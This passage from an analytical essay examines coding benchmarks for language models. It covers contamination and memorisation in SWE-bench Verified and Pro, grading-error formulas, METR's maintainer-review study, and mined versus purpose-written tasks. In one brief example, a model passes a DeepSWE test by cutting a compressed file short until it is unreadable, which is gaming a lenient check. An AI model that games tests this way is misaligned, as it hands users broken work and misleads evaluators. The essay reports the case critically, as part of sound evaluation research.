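| Canary strings | No | No | Only if developers filter for them | No |
| Restricted access | No | No | No | Yes |

Fresh tasks are the strongest defence against contamination in public code, but a task from March that can test a model trained in January may be contaminated for one trained in June. SWE-rebench compares each issue's date with each model's release date and marks results that might be contaminated. A fair comparison of models should use only tasks that are newer than all of them, which may leave very few. With 105 tasks and a resolve rate of 25%, the 95% interval is about ±8 points, even before allowing for clustering by repository.

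A recent issue can also come from an old and famous project, so a model may have seen much of its code in training. To reduce this advantage, *SWE-PRBench* gives lower priority to repositories with many stars, excludes pull requests that closely resemble material from known benchmark repositories, and limits collection to a six-month window. *SWE-PRBench* acknowledges that contamination remains possible and recommends using only pull requests merged after each model's training cutoff.

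SWE-Bench Pro requires copyleft licences for its open-source tasks. These licences might deter model developers from training on the code, for legal reasons, but the code is still public, and outsiders usually can't check what a company trained on.

In February 2026, OpenAI's probes found signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but they were rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch word for word. The licences may have helped limit contamination, but Pro was also newer, and its longer gold patches are far harder to reproduce from memory than a typical SWE-bench fix. To isolate the effect of the licence, researchers would have to compare fixes of similar age, length and popularity from projects with different licences.

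Private code offers the broadest protection, but testing a model hosted by another company means sending that company the code and the problem statement, and relying on its promise not to train on them. Privacy also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks, so researchers can't look for faults in Pro's private tasks as they did in its public ones.

The tasks in Pro's held-out set are secret, but they come from public repositories, so a model may still have trained on the original issues and fixes. Similar scores on the public and held-out sets would indicate that a model hadn't memorised the published tasks in particular, but wouldn't rule out contamination in both sets.

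A canary string is a unique text that benchmark builders put in their files so that model developers can find those files and remove them from training data. OpenAI recommends filtering strictly for these strings and putting datasets behind passwords. Both precautions depend on people's cooperation, and the filter will miss any task that someone copies without the string. Neither precaution affects the original pull request on GitHub.

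### When a model wrote the gold patch

Coding agents now write some of the pull requests that benchmark builders can mine, so a new benchmark may contain solutions and tests written by the models it evaluates. This could favour a model even if it never saw the task in training.

If model A wrote a merged pull request, it has already solved that problem at least once, perhaps with human help. Selecting such pull requests for a benchmark favours A, just as keeping only the tasks that a model failed puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose models A and B each resolve 50 of 100 tasks, with 20 in common. On the 50 tasks that A solved, A scores 100% and B scores 40%, even though they score the same on the full set.

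The tests can add a smaller advantage. Suppose A wrote 30% of the pull requests in a benchmark, and a fifth of those have tests that accept only one of several reasonable designs. If A repeats its own choice 80% of the time and B makes the same choice 50% of the time, A gains 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 1.8 percentage points, over B. The leading models' scores often differ by less than that, so this could change their order. Human review might reduce the effect if maintainers ask for changes before merging.

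The contamination studies described here measure what models have seen but not who wrote the fixes, so they can't show how large either advantage is in practice. Builders could record whether a person or a coding agent wrote each pull request, using the account name and any credit in the commit message. These records would miss model-generated code that a developer submitted without saying so. Builders could still compare A's lead over B on pull requests credited to A, to B and to people. If A's lead were largest on its own pull requests and smallest on B's, authorship would be a likely cause, provided the three groups contained similar kinds of work.

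## What a score on mined tasks measures

A model resolves 70% of the tasks in a mined benchmark, and a manager concludes that it could do 70% of the company's programming work. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The tasks resemble the company's work.
2. Each problem statement tells the solver what the solution has to do.
3. The tests pass correct solutions and fail wrong ones.
4. The model hadn't already seen the solutions.
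5. The company would accept a patch that passes the tests.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability people take it to measure. If a premise fails, the score may still support a narrower claim. For example, if only the first premise fails, the score is still a good guide to performance on the kind of work in the benchmark.

Many benchmark builders never say which ability they mean to measure. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, looked for such a statement in the publications behind eight current benchmarks and found it in two. For SWE-Bench Pro, they had to infer the ability, "software development capability", from a sentence about real-world development. Five of the eight, including Pro, report only a pass rate. Passing Pro's tests is evidence that a model can implement a described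 change, but much weaker evidence that it can work out what users need, design a system or review code.

For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI suggests a modest reading: the benchmark mainly tests whether models can fix simple bugs in a few well-known repositories.

Even within a single repository, separate tasks may not represent the work of maintaining it. Most mined benchmarks restore the human developers' code before every task, so a model never has to work with its own earlier mistakes. *SWE-Milestone* groups the history of seven projects into 98 development goals and has the agent build each one on top of its own previous work. Models that scored over 80% on the goals one at a time scored at most 38% when they had to continue from their own code. They kept adding features at a steady rate, but they broke features faster than they could repair them. These models dated from early 2026 or before,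 and newer ones may do better. Still, the same models attempted the same goals in both settings, so their scores on isolated tasks were a poor guide to how they would do over a longer stretch of work.

### How grading errors change a score

The errors that tests make in both directions fit into one formula. Let s be the share of tasks a model truly solves, r the chance that the tests reject a correct solution, and a the chance that they accept a wrong one. The observed resolve rate is then

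o = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a

Take r = 0.2 and a = 0.1. Two models that truly solve 70% and 80% of the tasks would score:

- 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59%
- 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 66%

Both scores are too low, and the gap between the models shrinks from ten points to seven. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − r − a. A perfect model would score 80% on this benchmark, and a model that got everything wrong would score 10%.

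One can also run the formula backwards to estimate s:

s = (o − a) / (1 − r − a)

This only helps someone who knows the error rates fairly well. A score of 66% corresponds to a true rate of 80% if r is 0.2 and a is 0.1, 70% if both are 0.1, and just under 66% if r is 0.1 and a is 0.2.

*Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less widely used programming languages, found both errors when it repaired some of its tests and regraded patches that Claude Opus 5.5 had already submitted. In one task, the repair removed a constraint on how the program represents its data, which the problem statement had never mentioned, and three previously rejected patches passed. In another, the repair added checks for behaviour that the statement required, and a patch that had passed now failed.

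As long as r and a are the same for every model, grading errors do not change the models' ranking. Memorisation breaks this condition. Suppose models A and B both truly solve 70% of the tasks, but A has memorised enough of the original fixes to supply half of the unstated names and messages that would otherwise cause correct solutions to be rejected. For A, r falls from 0.2 to 0.1. A now scores 66% and B scores 59%, the same scores as the two models above whose true rates differed by ten points. A reader cannot tell from the scores whether A is better at programming or has only memorised more of the fixes.

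The error rates can differ between models even when no model has memorised the tasks. Aggarwal and Hu flagged harder tasks more often for overly strict tests. A stronger model solves more of those tasks, so the tests may reject a larger share of its correct solutions and make its lead look smaller than it is.

Changes in rank are a poor way to detect such effects. When Wang, Xu and He removed Verified's misaligned tasks, most of the resulting shifts in rank were only one or two places. If two agents each solve 30 tasks that the other misses, the standard error of the difference between them is about eight tasks, so a lead of one or two tasks is too small to show which agent is better. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) argues that the SWE-bench leaderboard can no longer rank its top entries. The size of the change in each score is more informative. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues recalculated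 scores on five benchmarks, including Verified and Pro, without the tasks their auditor had flagged. Average scores rose on all five, and removing only the tasks with major faults still shifted results by several points.

### How models can score 80% when 30% of tasks are broken

A model can still pass many of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that OpenAI judged broken, so a score can exceed 70%. The audit's counts give a rough idea of how high a score could plausibly go.

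The agent-assisted review judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken. In 30 of these, the tests check too little, so a correct solution still passes. The other 170 might reject correct work. A model that solved every task except those 170 would score 561 out of 731, or 76.7%.

A model may also happen to choose the detail that a strict test requires. The top Verified submissions passed 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu had flagged. If the model passed the 170 tasks at the same rate, it would pass about 53 of them, which would raise the highest plausible score to 84%.

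A model could therefore reach the 80.3% that OpenAI cites without remembering or looking up any answers, but only if it solved about 95% of the remaining tasks. The later vendor-reported 89.9% is above the plausible maximum. To reach it on the same 731 tasks, a model would have to pass at least 96 of the 170, or 56%, which is hard to explain by lucky choices alone.

### What maintainers would merge

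Even perfect tests would not settle the fifth premise, because maintainers can reject working code that they find hard to read or inconsistent with the rest of the project. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, four maintainers decided whether to accept or reject code.

METR had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Five models released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025 had written the patches, and by METR's counts 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests. METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub as they would any pull request, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

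The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Some of the rejections must come from differences in taste between reviewers or from standards that have changed since the patches were written. METR treats 68% as the highest rate to expect and divides the models' merge rates by it, so a merge rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the models' merge rates were still 24 percentage points below their test scores on average. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

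The adjustment depends heavily on those 47 human patches. The gap was 35 points before it, and the gaps before and after together imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and won the maintainers' approval on about 23%. With only 47 patches, the true acceptance rate for human work could be from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 29 points. The maintainers were clearly stricter than the tests, but how much stricter is uncertain.

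Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, so the tests were wrong to accept them. Others were rejected only for style or for not following the project's conventions. The gap therefore overestimates a, because it includes code that works. The mix of reasons also varied by model, and GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

The models in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the code after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. But the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would not do for a real contributor. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for the models of late 2026.

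The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This doesn't necessarily contradict Aggarwal and Hu, who saw 61% of rejected patches pass after they loosened the tests. They had selected tasks with suspicious tests and patches that broke no existing features, while METR's sample included ordinary failures by weaker models. One issue in 27 is also compatible with a true rate as high as 18%. METR's low figure suggests that a typical patch that failed in 2024 or 2025 was invalid, but it is weak evidence about the few tasks that the best models still fail.

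### Mined or purpose-written tasks

OpenAI argues for purpose-written tasks because people wrote issues and pull requests to work with one another, often over a long exchange, so the request, code and tests don't always form a self-contained exercise. Someone who writes all three for a benchmark can make them fit together, and the solution isn't already on the web when the benchmark appears.

Purpose-written tasks can cover work that mining misses. *SWE-Atlas*, as Berndt and colleagues describe it, has 124 questions about how a codebase works and 90 tasks in which the model has to write tests. *FrontierCode* comes closer to METR's standard. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and set the criteria, which include keeping to the scope of the request and following the project's conventions. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. However, a language model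 judges some criteria, and the tasks aren't public, so outsiders can't audit them as they audited Pro.

One advantage of mining is that the tasks are realistic. Someone needed each change, in a codebase that had grown over years, and nobody chose the problem because it would make a good test. Mining also takes little enough work to produce thousands of tasks and to replace them as models learn the old ones. *DeepSWE*, which has only tasks written from scratch, has 113, and *FrontierSWE* has 34. If a model solves half the tasks, the 95% confidence interval is about ±9 points on DeepSWE and ±17 on FrontierSWE. DeepSWE loses little precision to clustering because its tasks are spread over 91 repositories.

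In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited patches that had passed to check whether tests written for a benchmark catch more wrong solutions than tests inherited from a pull request, as one would expect. An agent compares each patch with the problem statement and writes a test for every requirement it suspects the patch violates. It keeps only tests that the reference solution passes, and a second agent discards any test that requires more than the statement does. A patch that fails a remaining test counts as refuted.

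Yao and colleagues refuted 7.6% of the passing patches on Verified, 29.2% on Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE. At first sight the purpose-written tests are by far the worst. But these percentages depend on how often the models were wrong as well as on the tests. Models failed more often on DeepSWE, so its tests had many more wrong patches to catch for each correct one. The last column of the table instead divides the refuted patches by all the wrong ones, counting every patch that failed the original tests as wrong. This gives a rough estimate of a:

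| Benchmark | Origin of the tests | Attempts | Passed | Refuted | Estimated a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Pull requests | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 24% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public | Commits, with human review | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 24% |
| DeepSWE | Written for the benchmark | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 27% |

On this measure, the three sets of tests are about equally lenient. The comparison isn't exact, because the DeepSWE patches came from several models and all the others came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimates would be higher if some failed patches were correct or if the audit missed errors. The estimates provide no evidence that writing tests from scratch made them more thorough.

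Hand-written tests can accept broken solutions. One DeepSWE task requires compressed snapshots, but its test checks only that one compressed file is shorter than another. A model passed by cutting the end off a valid file to make it short enough, which left the file unreadable. Task statements written for a benchmark can also be incomplete. Yao and colleagues found a DeepSWE prompt that leaves unclear how the program should treat a file name containing a colon, though the reference solution handles that case.

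TestJack can only lower scores. It assumes that a benchmark's tests never require more than the task statement does, so it doesn't check whether any failed patches are correct. Control over the statement should help most with correct patches that the tests reject, but TestJack's results can't show whether it does.

Some builders combine the two approaches. SWE-Milestone takes its changes from real projects, but an agent writes new requirements from the gold patches and aligns them with the tests. People then check that each task is solvable. SWE-Bench Pro also pairs real changes with rewritten statements. Both benchmarks keep the real codebase and change but replace the original request, which seems reasonable for testing implementation. To test whether a model can handle the vague requests that people write, a builder would have to keep the original issue and find a more flexible way to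 grade the answers.

### What laboratories report

Late-2026 model reports have partly moved away from mined tasks. Berndt and colleagues list nine coding benchmarks from the reports on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. All three reports include DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. The three mined benchmarks on the list (SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Multimodal) appear only in Anthropic's report.

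Laboratories had already begun to qualify their scores on mined tasks. Ganhotra points to a note about evidence of memorisation beside the Pro score in OpenAI's April 2026 launch of GPT-5.5, and to a similar footnote in the release of Claude Opus 4.7. He objects that the laboratories still used the numbers as headline results. He also objects to private benchmarks such as Expert-SWE, on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 without describing the tasks or how it had vetted them, and without giving results for competitors' models.

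Ganhotra's remedy, an audit trail with every leaderboard, would also apply to such internal benchmarks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more detailed standard, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its first two parts cover task validity, which means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability in question, and outcome validity, which means that a positive result indicates success. Under the third part, on reporting, builders should name the ability they want to measure, estimate how much known flaws affect the results, report statistical significance and compare agents with simple baselines.

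Baselines can reveal flaws in a benchmark. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, because some requests were impossible and the benchmark counted inaction as success. Mined coding tasks don't have this flaw, because an empty patch can't pass a fail-to-pass test. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench, and found flaws in task validity in seven and in outcome validity in seven. None met every reporting criterion, and eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design.

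Publishing a verdict on each task matters more than publishing the overall share of bad ones, because others can then act on it. *One to More, More to One* (2026) reports results on a cleaned set of 618 Pro tasks and gives the reason for each group of exclusions:

| Reason for exclusion | Tasks |
|---|---|
| A public audit found clear evidence of a faulty specification | 83 |
| Two families of models found the task underspecified | 26 |
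| The reference patch fails the tests | 3 |
| OpenAI's audit found that the prompt and tests disagree | 1 |

The researchers removed a task only if someone had released specific evidence against it. OpenAI had judged at least 200 tasks broken but didn't publish its labels for individual tasks, so only one exclusion came from its audit.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues recommend publishing a score on the cleaned tasks beside the original score. The cleaned score will usually be higher, partly because faulty tasks are gone and partly because the excluded tasks tend to be hard. It also still counts any wrong patches that passed the remaining tests as correct.

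A laboratory could correct for both kinds of error by having developers check a random sample of its model's patches. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, and developers check 50 of the passing patches and 50 of the failing ones. If 5 of the passing patches are wrong and 10 of the failing ones are correct, the estimated number of tasks solved is 400 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.2, or 380. The score falls from 80% to 76%, with a margin of error of about 7 points, which a larger sample would reduce. The correction remains valid when error rates differ between models, because developers check each model's own patches.
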